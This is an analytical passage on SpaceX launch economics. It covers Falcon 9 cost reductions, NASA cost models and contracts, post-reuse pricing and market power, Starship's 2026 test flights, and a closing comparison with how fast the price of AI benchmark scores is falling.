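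Falcon 9's capacity rose by a third, from 17,100 to 22,800 kg with no landing fuel and from 13,150 to about 17,500 kg with enough fuel to land on a ship at sea. With that landing fuel on board, launching a kilogram cost about $3,700 in 2016, down from $4,900 the year before, in 2018 dollars.

To estimate when data centres in space might become affordable, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) studied SpaceX's price history in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They found that its price per kilogram, after inflation, fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it had launched. But the big drops on their chart came when Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket made of three Falcon 9 boosters side by side, entered service. That looks more like the effect of new designs than of practice with an old one.

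### Dividing up the fall

These prices allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall came from SpaceX's cheaper way of designing and building rockets, how much from making Falcon 9 bigger, and how much from reuse. The estimate starts from Jones's average of $18,500 per kilogram for systems that first flew between 1970 and 2000. The first Falcon 9 cost about $5,400 per kilogram at the middle of its 2010 price range.

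The effect of reuse has to be estimated from costs, because SpaceX has not passed the saving on in its list price. This estimate is for boosters that fly 20 times, with reuse cutting payload by 23%, the penalty implied by the figures above. Under the break-even formula, the cost per kilogram is 13% lower than for an expendable Falcon 9 if refurbishment costs 40% as much as a new booster, and 36% lower if it costs 10% as much.

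| Change | Cost per kilogram afterwards, 2018 dollars | Reduction | Share of the whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 enters, 2010 | $5,400 | 3.5 times | 53–62% |
| Bigger, more powerful Falcon 9, 2016 | $2,800 | 1.9 times | 27–32% |
| Reuse, if customers received the whole saving | $1,800–2,500 | 1.1–1.6 times | 7–19% |

The reductions multiply, so each share is the logarithm of one reduction divided by the logarithm of all three together.

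These shares depend heavily on the starting price. With Elvis's lower figure of $10,000, the first Falcon 9 accounts for 38–47% of the fall, the bigger rocket for 36–44% and reuse for 9–26%. Using the 9,000 kg that the first version could really lift moves another six or seven percentage points from the first Falcon 9 to the bigger one. In every case, reuse explains at most about a quarter of the fall. For a customer with one light satellite, however, the extra capacity is worth nothing, while reuse could in principle cut the cost of the flight by a third to a half.

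The first Falcon 9 was also less of a breakthrough than the drop from $18,500 suggests. Jones puts the Saturn V at $5,200 per kilogram, so in 2010 SpaceX roughly matched NASA's 1968 figure, though with a rocket less than a tenth of the size.

Size also affected the price per kilogram within SpaceX's own range. The 2012 brochure offers the Falcon 1e, an enlarged version of the company's first rocket, at $10.9 million for 1,010 kg. That is $10,800 per kilogram, about twice the Falcon 9 price, though the two rockets shared an engine and methods. It is still at most about a third of the price Jones gives for Pegasus, a small American rocket of the 1990s. SpaceX's methods made a small rocket cheap for its size, but reaching the Falcon 9's price per kilogram also took a much larger rocket. The Falcon 1e never flew, so it is unknown whether SpaceX could have delivered it at the advertised price.

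SpaceX may also have sold early Falcon 9 launches at a loss. Musk insisted in 2011 that the prices were not "teaser" rates and that the company had been profitable every year since 2007. But NASA was paying SpaceX for development during those years, so its profits are weak evidence of what a launch cost. The factory could support up to 12 missions a year, but Falcon 9 flew only five times in its first three years. A price of $54 million probably made sense only at the flight rate SpaceX hoped for.

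### Why the first Falcon 9 was cheap

No public data separate the effects of SpaceX's various practices, but it is fairly clear how each of them could have saved money.

**In-house manufacture.** SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* (2015) lists the parts the company developed itself, including the engines on both stages, the tanks, the electronics, the guidance software and the ground equipment. SpaceX estimated that subcontracting multiplies costs by three to five, and profit margins alone probably don't explain that increase. If every layer of subcontractors added 30% for overhead and profit, it would take about four layers to triple a cost and about six to multiply it by five. With fewer layers, the rest of the increase would have to come from the work that each handover creates, such as writing specifications, negotiating contracts and inspecting parts twice.

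Making parts in-house also adds fixed costs. A specialist that sells valves to several industries can spread the cost of its factory across all of them, whereas SpaceX has to pay for its own whether or not it is launching. In-house manufacture therefore suits a company that expects to build many rockets.

Falcon 9 has nine Merlin engines on the booster and one more, adapted for use in space, on the upper stage. Before it reused boosters, SpaceX therefore gained experience from building ten engines for each launch. At the 15% learning rate that Su and colleagues assume for rockets, each tenfold increase in the total number of engines built lowers the cost of making one by about 42%. Jones notes that other rockets use two or three kinds of engine to gain performance, at a higher cost.

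Having nine engines also means that more can fail. If each has a 0.5% chance of failing in flight, the chance that at least one fails is 4.4%. But the rocket can finish its mission on eight, and the chance that two or more fail is only about 0.09%, compared with 0.5% for a rocket with a single engine. This assumes that a failing engine does not damage its neighbours. In October 2012, Falcon 9 lost an engine 79 seconds into a flight and still delivered its cargo to the Space Station, although a small satellite on the same rocket ended up in the wrong orbit and was lost.

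Using several small engines instead of one large one later helped with landing as well. An empty booster weighs about 26 tonnes, and one early Merlin engine could produce about 67 tonnes of thrust. A booster with a single large engine would have had far too much thrust to land gently.

**A simple design.** SpaceX's *Falcon 9 Overview*, an archived page from 2013, describes the upper stage's tank as a shorter version of the booster's, made with most of the same tools. Both stages burn kerosene, which is less efficient than hydrogen. By the rocket equation, if the upper stage has to supply 4.65 km per second, half of the total, a Merlin engine with an exhaust speed of 3.35 km per second gets 25% of the stage's starting mass to orbit. A hydrogen engine, at about 4.4 km per second, would get 35% there. But hydrogen needs a different engine, bigger tanks and separate equipment at the launch pad.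 SpaceX made up for the lower efficiency with a bigger rocket, which was sensible because propellant accounts for less than 1% of the price.

**Few managers and small crews.** The 2012 brochure attributes SpaceX's low costs partly to removing "the traditional layers of management". Musk was both chief executive and chief engineer, so departments did not have to negotiate trade-offs between cost and performance. By SpaceX's own comparison, its automated countdown allowed launch crews a tenth of the usual size. Jones also attributes some of the savings to a young workforce willing to work a lot of unpaid overtime.

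SpaceX learned to land boosters by trying to bring them down under control after they had sent a customer's payload on its way to orbit, when they would normally have fallen into the sea. In January 2015 one ran out of hydraulic fluid and crashed into the landing ship, and in April another came down too hard because of a sticking valve. These failures cost little because the customer had already paid for the rocket. The DC-X, by contrast, was a dedicated test vehicle, and its loss ended the programme.

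A rocket failure is cheap only when no one's payload is on board. In June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the Space Station broke up in flight, and in September 2016 another exploded on the pad during a test and destroyed a customer's satellite.

### NASA's estimate of what Falcon 9 would have cost

The best-known measure of SpaceX's efficiency concerns the cost of developing the Falcon 9 and comes from a set of NASA slides, *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). NAFCOM, the NASA–Air Force Cost Model, predicts a vehicle's cost from the weight of its parts and settings that describe how the project is run.

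NASA first ran the model in late 2010 with data from SpaceX. The model estimated that developing the rocket would cost $3,977 million if NASA did it in its usual way and $1,695 million with a more commercial approach, in 2010 dollars. (The detailed table for the second estimate adds up to $1,659 million, so two digits may have been swapped.) NASA staff then visited SpaceX and corrected the inputs. They found, for example, that the first run had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics, which cost far more per kilogram. More of the rocket also came from Falcon 1 than they had assumed. They ran the model again for a cost-plus contract and a fixed-price contract, and included two test rockets instead of one.

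| Millions of 2010 dollars | Cost-plus contract | Fixed-price contract |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 589 | 298 |
| Upper stage | 244 | 113 |
| Putting the vehicle together | 67 | 33 |
| Contractor's fee | 104 | 0 |
| Programme support | 94 | 0 |
| Contingency | 285 | 0 |
| Total | 1,383 | 443 |

Comparing these two totals gives the 68% saving that Jones reports. However, both totals are model estimates. Musk said SpaceX spent just over $300 million, not $443 million, from the start of design to the first launch. The model's fixed-price estimate without the two test rockets is also $300 million, which is encouraging, though NASA made it after seeing how SpaceX worked.

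About half of the gap comes from the last three rows of costs, which NASA left out of the fixed-price estimate. This is partly reasonable, because under a fixed price the company has to cover its own profit and overruns, but an investor or a later customer still has to pay for them. Without these three rows, the estimates are $900 million and $443 million, a saving of 51%.

That saving depends on the assumptions the analysts entered into the model for each project. For the fixed-price version they entered no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, disciplined early engineering and funding fixed in advance. For the cost-plus version they entered opposite or nearly opposite assumptions. NASA listed these in order of their weight in the model, with oversight first. The model can therefore estimate how much an efficient team saves, based on past projects,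 but its estimate is not evidence that a fixed-price contract makes a team efficient. Its database also contained no commercial projects at the time.

The estimates were also unstable. Correcting the inputs cut the cost-plus figure from $3,977 million to $1,383 million, a 65% fall, about as large as the difference the comparison is supposed to measure. NASA said it had not analyzed in detail why its estimates and SpaceX's actual costs differed so much, and passed on SpaceX's explanations.

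Even so, SpaceX probably did develop the rocket cheaply. $300 million was very little for a rocket of this class, and Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* cites a NASA report that the agency itself spent a few hundred million dollars on the Falcon 9 part of the work. But cheap development explains little of the fall in launch prices. If SpaceX had spent the extra $940 million and recovered it over 100 launches, each launch would have cost $9.4 million more, or about $400 per kilogram at full capacity. The saving matters more for entering the market, because a company with a few hundred million dollars could attempt Falcon 9 but not a rocket that cost $1.4 billion.

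### Public money and three lost rockets

SpaceX did not have a few hundred million dollars of its own when it started, and NASA paid nearly half the combined cost of developing Falcon 9 and the Dragon capsule. The money came through Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), the 2006 programme that paid companies as they reached agreed milestones. NASA's agreement with SpaceX began at $278 million for three demonstration flights and grew to $396 million as NASA added milestones. SpaceX put in over $450 million.

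In December 2008 NASA also gave SpaceX a contract worth $1.6 billion for at least 12 cargo flights to the Space Station, with an option to raise the total to $3.1 billion. That was $133 million per flight, or about $115 million in 2011 dollars by Musk's account. Since the rocket alone sold for $54 million, a little over half of the $115 million paid for Dragon and its operations. SpaceX had to cover any overruns. In May 2011 it had orders for over 40 flights worth more than $3 billion, so NASA's 12 flights provided about half of its expected revenue.

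SpaceX won the cargo contract at the end of a year in which it had nearly gone out of business. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, was small, with a single Merlin engine on the booster. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the customer for the first two flights. On the first, in March 2006, a fuel leak caused a fire that ended the flight after about half a minute. On the second, a year later, propellant sloshing in the upper stage sent it out of control before it reached orbit. On the third, in August 2008, the booster still had a little thrust after the stages separated and ran into the upper stage. That rocket was carrying satellites for the US military, NASA and Malaysia.

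SpaceX fixed the third problem by delaying separation by a few seconds, and flew again eight weeks later with a dummy payload. Falcon 1 reached orbit on 28 September 2008. Musk has said that this launch used the last of the money for Falcon 1 and that another failure would have ended the company.

NASA therefore committed public money unusually early. It signed the COTS agreement five months after Falcon 1's first failure, and awarded the cargo contract after one successful flight of that much smaller rocket, 18 months before Falcon 9 first flew. A buyer that insisted on a launch record, as the military did for its larger satellites, could not have made either deal. NASA could take the risk partly because food and spare parts are much easier to replace than a $500 million satellite.

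Public money was not enough by itself. Rocketplane Kistler lost its own COTS agreement because it lacked private money. Musk's own fortune got SpaceX through three Falcon 1 failures, and the fourth attempt happened to work. Su and colleagues describe its success as "far from certain". In their model, United Launch Alliance without a rival has a 7% chance of a new rocket each year, which means a nearly even chance of going ten years without one. If Falcon 1 had failed a fourth time, the stall in American launch prices could easily have lasted another decade.

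In 2011, Musk credited COTS for the turnaround, calling it "a small investment". He had an interest in praising a programme that paid his company, but NASA did get a working cargo service and a cheaper rocket for less than its own model's estimate for the rocket alone.

### What the patent record adds

Gaetani and Whalley argue that the break between the old space industry and the new one was much less sharp than in the story of a new company replacing a stagnant industry. They collected American patents granted since 1976 and defined space technology in three ways. The narrowest definition covers the 6,762 patents in the patent office's category for spacecraft and their equipment. For a wider one, they trained a classifier on the text of those patents and used it to find similar inventions in other categories. The widest follows a list of space technologies that the European Space Agency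 and the data company Dealroom drew up, and it includes satellites, software and communications.

New firms have produced a growing share of these patents since the surge of the 1990s, but still a minority. Their patents draw more on scientific research than those of established firms, which mostly build on earlier work. The regions that dominated space patents in the Cold War still do, whereas car patents have spread across the country.

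Gaetani and Whalley suggest that the government helped innovation most by creating markets where private firms could make money, first in satellite services and later, through NASA, in deliveries to the Space Station.

Patents are a poor guide to the cost of launch, though, because lowering it depended on things that companies rarely patent, such as building parts in-house, using the same basic engine design ten times per rocket, cutting out layers of management and accepting a less efficient fuel. Gaetani and Whalley acknowledge that patents cover software poorly, and landing a booster requires software to guide it. But they argue that landing also depended on advances in engines, heat-resistant materials and computing, which patents do capture.

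A more serious problem with counting patents is that SpaceX, the company responsible for the fall in price, patented very little. Musk told Wired in 2012 that SpaceX had essentially no patents, because Chinese competitors would use them as a recipe book. A patent count would therefore show established firms in the lead even if SpaceX had done most of the useful work on rockets.

The 1990s also show that creating a market may not be enough to lower prices. Satellite operators' demand for launches collapsed before any American company had cut prices by much. The NASA cargo contract was different because it guaranteed one company at least 12 flights at a fixed price, whatever happened to the satellite business.

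SpaceX did build on older technology, as Gaetani and Whalley argue. The Merlin engine's fuel injector uses a design from the Apollo lunar lander, and the idea of clustering engines so that a rocket could survive losing one came from the Saturn rockets. SpaceX built its factory near Los Angeles, and its user's guide lists the region's "rich aerospace talent pool" as an advantage. The older aerospace industry had trained many of the people SpaceX hired and developed much of the technology, but it had not used them to build a cheap rocket.

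## Launch prices and market power since reuse became routine

SpaceX flew its first used booster in March 2017. Since then its cost per launch has probably fallen by almost half, but the list price of a Falcon 9 flight has risen, and after adjusting for inflation it is only about a tenth lower. SpaceX has kept most of the saving from reuse and spent it on Starship.

### The list price

The last column of the table adjusts for US consumer prices, as in the earlier price tables.

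| Year | List price | In 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $62 million | $64 million |
| 2022 | $67 million | $58 million |
| 2025 | $70 million | $55 million |
| 2026 | $74 million | $57 million |

The last two prices come from Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. SpaceX blamed its 2022 price increase on "excessive levels of inflation", which was fair, since consumer prices had risen faster than the price of a launch. The 2026 increase is harder to attribute to inflation because it was roughly twice the inflation rate.

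The well-known figure of $2,720 per kilogram is therefore out of date. The same calculation with the 2026 price gives about $3,250, or $4,200 if the booster keeps enough fuel to land at sea. According to New Space Economy, customers rarely fill a flight to its maximum payload, so most pay more than that per kilogram.

### What a launch costs SpaceX

In 2020 Musk put the marginal cost of a flight on a used booster at $15 million. The same year Christopher Couluris, a SpaceX director, put the cost of a launch at $28 million and said that this covered everything. The figures are compatible if Couluris included a share of the staff, pads and factory, which Musk's marginal cost leaves out.

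SpaceX's 2026 prospectus allows a rough check, because the accounts in a prospectus must be audited. SpaceX's launch business is part of a segment called Space, which also includes the Dragon capsule and development work for NASA and the military. The totals below are calculated from the yearly changes that SpaceX reports. For example, the segment's direct costs fell by $189 million, or 12.2%, in 2025, so they must have gone from about $1,550 million to $1,360 million.

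| Space segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.57 billion | $3.81 billion | $4.10 billion |
| Direct costs | $1.68 billion | $1.55 billion | $1.36 billion |
| Share of revenue left after direct costs | 53% | 59% | 67% |
| Falcon launches for customers | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| Launch service revenue per customer launch | $60 million | $58 million | $60 million |
| Direct costs per customer launch | $51 million | $34 million | $32 million |

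The $32 million for 2025 is probably too high for a plain satellite launch, because the direct costs include Dragon missions and development contracts, but it leaves out research and head office costs. It is close to Couluris's figure and about twice Musk's.

Customers paid about the same per launch in all three years, while the segment's direct costs fell by $317 million. More reuse cut depreciation by $320 million over the same period, which can account for the whole fall. Some of the wider margin comes from an accounting change, because SpaceX moved about $113 million of launch costs to its internet business as Starlink took a larger share of the flights. Without that change, the 2025 margin would have been 64%, still 11 points higher than in 2023.

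The revenue per launch is a rough average, since some customer launches belong to the development contracts and Falcon Heavy costs more than Falcon 9. A large price cut would still have lowered it noticeably.

### Where the money went

Despite these margins, the Space segment lost $657 million in 2025 and another $662 million in the first three months of 2026 because of its spending on Starship. It spent about $3.0 billion on research and development in 2025, mainly for the new rocket, up from $1.8 billion in 2024. Without that spending, it would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion in 2025. It also spent $3.8 billion on buildings and equipment that year, and most of the increase in that spending went into Starship's launch sites.

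Falcon 9 seems to be very profitable, though a reader who saw only SpaceX's total or its Space segment's result could easily conclude that reusable rockets lose money. *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (Via Satellite, 2026) reports that the company lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. Its AI business had the largest operating loss, $6.4 billion.

The segment accounts don't give the cost of a Falcon 9 flight, which would settle the matter, or the cost of refurbishing a booster. They also contain no price for most flights, because SpaceX does not charge itself for launching Starlink. It adds the cost of those launches to the value of the satellites and writes it off over their lives. An investor can see that Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, but not how much of that depended on getting its launches at cost.

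### Why the price did not follow the cost

A company with a cheaper product has no reason to charge much less than its nearest rival, unless the lower price brings in enough extra customers. Economists express the second condition with a formula. If a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%, a seller without rivals makes the most profit at the price

p = c × ε / (ε − 1)

where c is the marginal cost. Su and colleagues' estimate for American government launches implies that ε is about 1.6, which makes the best price 2.67 times the cost.

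For a new Falcon 9, which cost SpaceX about $50 million to launch, the formula gives a monopoly price of $133 million. SpaceX could not charge that while Arianespace and Russia were selling launches for much less. At Couluris's figure of $28 million, the formula gives $75 million, almost exactly the 2026 list price. The match is partly luck, since Musk's figure of $15 million would give $40 million, and commercial customers may respond to price differently from the government. Still, the price may have stayed flat because competition had already pushed it below the monopoly price, so SpaceX could keep the savings when reuse cut its costs.

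On this account, SpaceX will want to cut its price only when its costs fall further or a rival gets closer. If commercial demand were very sensitive to price, SpaceX would earn more by charging less than $74 million. With a price elasticity (ε) of 3, its best price would be about $42 million. SpaceX knows far more about its customers than outsiders do, and it has raised the price instead.

SpaceX has another reason to keep the price up. A Falcon 9 carrying a customer's satellite can't also carry Starlink satellites. In March 2026 Starlink had 10.3 million subscribers and about 9,600 satellites, or roughly 1,070 subscribers per satellite. A launch of 29 satellites therefore supports about 31,000 subscribers, who together pay around $25 million a year at the average of $66 a month. If the satellites last five years, that comes to over $120 million, which has to cover the satellites, the launch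 and the ground network. An extra satellite probably brings in less than the average one. Even so, a launch sold for $74 million may not be worth much more to SpaceX than one it keeps for itself.

### Starlink as a customer

Falcon 9 flies as often as it does largely because SpaceX launches its own Starlink satellites. SpaceX launched 395 Falcon rockets from 2023 to 2025, and 274 of them carried Starlink. Starlink flights rose from 63 a year to 122, while flights for customers rose from 33 to 45 and then slipped to 43. *SpaceX Initiation Report* (Granda, 2026), an investment analyst's study, describes launch as having changed from a scarce, made-to-order service into an industrial operation. That is true of how SpaceX operates, but most of the growth has been in flights for SpaceX itself, and the company tells investors to expect this to continue.

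The extra Starlink flights spread SpaceX's fixed costs over almost four times as many launches, which lowers the cost of the launches that customers buy. SpaceX could also test older boosters on Starlink flights. If one failed on its thirtieth flight, SpaceX would lose only its own satellites. Successful flights could build the record that makes other customers willing to fly on used rockets.

Starlink gives SpaceX the demand for launches that a large government order might have provided during the stall. A company could not have created this demand for itself without a fairly cheap rocket, because a constellation of thousands of satellites needs hundreds of launches, which would have cost several times as much on older American rockets. SpaceX started selling Starlink service in 2020, three years after it first reused a booster.

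Some of the saving has probably reached Starlink's subscribers. Their average monthly payment fell from $99 in 2023 to $81 in 2025 and $66 in early 2026. SpaceX attributes the fall mainly to cheaper plans and expansion into more countries, so existing subscribers did not necessarily get a discount. But many new subscribers live where laying cable is too expensive, and they often had no other way to get broadband.

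Starlink also makes SpaceX look more dominant in the launch market than it is. Fortune (2026) reports the prospectus's claim that SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023. The 2,213 tonnes reported for 2025 are 82% of BryceTech's world total but 69% of the larger total in Jonathan's Space Pages, so whether the claim holds for that year depends on which count is right. Most of that mass is probably Starlink, so SpaceX's share is a poor measure of how many launches other customers buy from it or what alternatives they have.

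### What rivals did

SpaceX's prices changed its rivals' behaviour before reuse did. In 2016 the Air Force hired it to launch a GPS satellite for $82.7 million. An Air Force general said this was about 40% below United Launch Alliance's price, which implies that United Launch Alliance would have charged about $138 million. SpaceX's bid was a third higher than its list price. Extra checks and services for military customers add to the cost, but SpaceX also had little reason to go lower because United Launch Alliance had not bid. When the two companies competed for the next GPS launch in 2017, SpaceX won at $96.5 million.

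United Launch Alliance cut the price of the Atlas V by about a third, so SpaceX's arrival also benefited customers who never flew with it. United Launch Alliance then replaced both of its rockets with the Vulcan, which first flew in January 2024. The Space Force cleared the Vulcan to carry military satellites in March 2025. The rocket is expendable, though the company plans to recover only the two booster engines, which are the most expensive part.

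Blue Origin's New Glenn is larger than Falcon 9 but is its nearest American equivalent. It reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025 and landed its booster on its second that November. SpaceX says in its prospectus that its 2015 landing gave it a lead of at least ten years, and New Glenn's landing came one month short of that. Getting from one landing to flying the same booster twenty times also takes much more work, as SpaceX's record between 2015 and 2020 showed.

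Two Chinese rockets with boosters designed to land, the Zhuque-3 from the private company LandSpace and the state-built Long March 12A, first reached orbit in December 2025. Both lost their boosters during the landing attempt. Europe was further behind. Its Ariane 6, which first flew in July 2024, is expendable, and its reusable rocket, Themis, was still a prototype for short test hops at the end of 2025.

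These rockets could eventually put pressure on SpaceX's prices, but the launch schedule for December 2026 suggests that they had not yet done so. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場*, lists a flight carrying 32 OneWeb satellites and another for Amazon's Leo network. Both networks compete with SpaceX's Starlink, so their owners have more reason than most customers to avoid paying SpaceX, but they were still buying its launches. The same month's schedule included several American spy satellites and a Space Force mission.

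Some governments will pay extra to have a launcher of their own, as Europe did with Ariane. That will keep SpaceX's rivals in business, but it won't necessarily make them cheap. A protected supplier with eight or ten launches a year has the same problem with fixed costs that United Launch Alliance had. China is the most likely exception, because the large satellite networks it is planning could give its rockets the kind of captive demand that Starlink gives Falcon 9.

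### Starship at the end of 2026

Starship's first 13 test flights were all suborbital by design. Flight 14, on 28 September 2026, reached orbit. One of the upper stage's six engines shut down on the way up, and SpaceX announced that it would not try for orbit. Controllers reversed that decision about ten minutes later because the mission did not need that engine again. Foust reports that another engine then burned for 19 seconds and put the vehicle into a roughly circular orbit at 275 km, where it released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, a new and larger model. SpaceX brought the upper stage down early as a precaution. Both stages splashed down, and SpaceX recovered neither.

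Starship's Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November. SpaceX hoped to catch both stages with the mechanical arms on its launch tower in Texas, but a low-fuel alarm sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, 2026). The upper stage released another 26 satellites and came back after 22 and a half hours in space. It restarted three engines and flipped upright, and the tower caught it (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket* (2026) calls the catch the first recovery of a Starship from orbit.

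This was harder than landing a booster. The Shuttle's orbiter had also come back from orbit, but it needed months of work before it could fly again, and SpaceX has not yet shown that Starship avoids such delays. By mid-November SpaceX had caught boosters on three flights and reflown boosters twice, but it had never reflown an upper stage.

Starship's Flight 16 will not change that, because it will use two new vehicles (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). SpaceX had meant to launch it from Florida, but a launch from there may now have to wait until February, and a planned date of 10 December has disappeared from FAA documents. According to 林, SpaceX test-fired both stages in Texas on 5 December and expects to launch on 16 December at the earliest, with another 26 satellites on board.

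Musk said in September that SpaceX would refly both stages at the end of the year "or, more likely, early next year", and aimed for rapid reflight in 2027. His dates often slip. In early August he expected to try catching the upper stage that month, but SpaceX did it in November. Three months is a short delay for a rocket programme. The X-33 was four and a half years behind schedule when NASA gave up on it.

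SpaceX is already committed to Starship. In August it abruptly stopped launching Starlink on Falcon 9 from Florida, although it still does so from California. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, written for Europeans, lists failure or delay in developing Starship first among the risks. If Starlink moves to Starship, Falcon 9 will lose three-quarters of its flights, and its remaining customers will have to cover more of the fixed costs.

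### What a price below $200 per kilogram requires

The lowest forecasts are based on Starship. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google predicted that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At about that price, launching an AI data centre into orbit, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight, would cost roughly as much per kilowatt of computing power each year as a data centre on the ground pays for electricity, excluding the cost of the satellites and chips. Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is higher, at about $300 per kilogram in 2040.

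The Google forecast assumes that SpaceX's price keeps falling by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles, and that this takes around 180 Starship launches a year. Recent prices do not fit that pattern. The 7,400 tonnes that Fortune cites from the prospectus must be SpaceX's total since its first launch, because the yearly figures from 2023 to March 2026 add up to only 5,678. So the company had launched about 1,700 tonnes by the end of 2022, and its total has since doubled slightly more than twice. At 20% per doubling, the price should have fallen by 37%, but it fell by only about 3% after inflation between the 2022 and 2026 price lists.

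SpaceX's costs may well have followed the learning curve during those years, but its prices stopped following it once the company had no close rival. Forecasting prices from a learning curve requires assuming that somebody will force the company to pass on its savings.

The cost itself also has to fall a long way. Suppose, in round numbers, that building both stages of a Starship costs $100 million, and that each flight costs another $10 million for propellant, operations and refurbishment and carries 100 tonnes, which is SpaceX's design goal.

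| Flights per vehicle | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 |
| 5 | $300 |
| 10 | $200 |
| 20 | $150 |

Starship's size would make it cheaper per kilogram than every earlier rocket in Jones's table even if SpaceX discarded it after every flight. To reach $200 per kilogram, each stage must average ten flights. By the formula for landings, that means catching at least nine out of ten, and SpaceX has so far caught one upper stage. The $10 million cost per flight matters just as much, because if refurbishing the heat shield and engines added another $10 million, the cost would stay above $200 per kilogram however many times the vehicle flew.

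Development spending also has to be spread over the flights. If SpaceX kept spending $3 billion a year on research and launched 180 times a year with 100 tonnes on each flight, that would add $167 per kilogram. At 1,000 launches a year, it would add $30. SpaceX expects this spending to level off once Starship is in regular service.

Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour. At 100 tonnes each, they would carry about 450 times the mass SpaceX launched in 2025. No outside market comes close to needing this, so the demand would again have to come from SpaceX. The company wants 100,000 V3 satellites for Starlink, which now has about 11,000 satellites in low Earth orbit, and a million more for an orbital data centre network called Starmind. At 26 satellites per flight, the 100,000 for Starlink would take about 3,850 flights, or 770 a year over five years. That is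 more than four times the rate in the Google forecast, so Starlink alone could provide enough demand to reach the forecast rate if it has enough subscribers to pay for that many satellites.

SpaceX plans to start launching its own AI satellites as early as 2028, so Google would be buying launches from a competitor. SpaceX would launch them at cost, as it does with Starlink, while Google would pay whatever price SpaceX set, unless New Glenn or a Chinese rocket offered a similar price.

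## Whether AI development has the incentives that stalled launch

Launch customers have missed out on low prices in two ways. For decades no company cut the cost, and when SpaceX did, it kept most of the saving from reuse because no rival could match it. Both had more to do with buyers and sellers than with engineering, which suggests an argument about artificial intelligence:

1. Launch stalled mainly because of how governments bought launches and how companies sold them.
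2. The conditions behind the stall were few buyers, buyers who cared little about price, payment by cost, protected suppliers and low volume.
3. AI development lacks those conditions.
4. AI is therefore unlikely to stall in that way for as long as it lacks them.

Little published work compares the two industries directly, so every step that carries a lesson from rockets to AI is inference.

### How firm the claim about launch is

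There is good evidence that the way launches were bought and sold caused much of the stall. United Launch Alliance cut the Atlas V's price by about a third when it faced competition, and the first Falcon 9 used methods engineers had known for decades. But even an industry with perfect incentives would have learned slowly, because the total tonnage launched doubled only twice in forty years.

The list of conditions is less certain. The Soviet Union had a single buyer and completely protected suppliers, yet it built several of the cheapest rockets of the period. Subsidies may have made them look cheaper than they were, but if the prices are even roughly right, a single buyer and protected suppliers are not enough to make launch expensive. Low volume was probably the most damaging of the five conditions. The Soviet Union flew its rockets often, and in Su and colleagues' model, state-run launching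 does well largely because the government launches about twice as much.

If AI development lacks the conditions that stalled launch, it will not stall for those reasons, which is close to true by definition, but it could still stall for others. The comparison with launch helps predict AI progress only if such conditions are a common cause of stalls, and the history of one industry is not enough to establish that.

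### What corresponds to cost per kilogram

Cost per kilogram measures the cost of a fixed service. The closest equivalent in AI is the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks.

The cost of training the largest model is comparable to a rocket's development budget, not to the cost of a launch. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this training cost is growing 3.5-fold a year. Developers are spending more because they are building more capable models, much as SpaceX's spending on Starship rose while the cost of a Falcon 9 flight fell.

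Benchmark scores are a less reliable measure than kilograms to orbit. A kilogram in orbit is the same whichever rocket delivers it, but a model can score well on an exam because its training data contained the questions.

A fixed score also leaves out what the best models can do, which is what most people mean by AI progress. The equivalent for rockets is the heaviest payload anyone can lift, and no American rocket matched the Saturn V's 140 tonnes during the stall. The best AI models, by contrast, have kept improving. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year.

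### How fast the price of a score has fallen

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of this price. The study uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and finds the cheapest way to reach a given score on each at different dates over the past three years.

In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, more than 700 times cheaper.

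Overall, the price of a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Roodman and Bye calculate that the overall price fell four times faster than for DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing power, 18 times faster than for lithium batteries and 54 times faster than for electricity in the century to 1973. Launch is at the slow end of that list, near electricity. Its average cost per kilogram took 65 years to fall 22-fold. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given AI score would fall that much in under 15 months.

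The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

Other studies find that prices have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark level falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only threefold on another.

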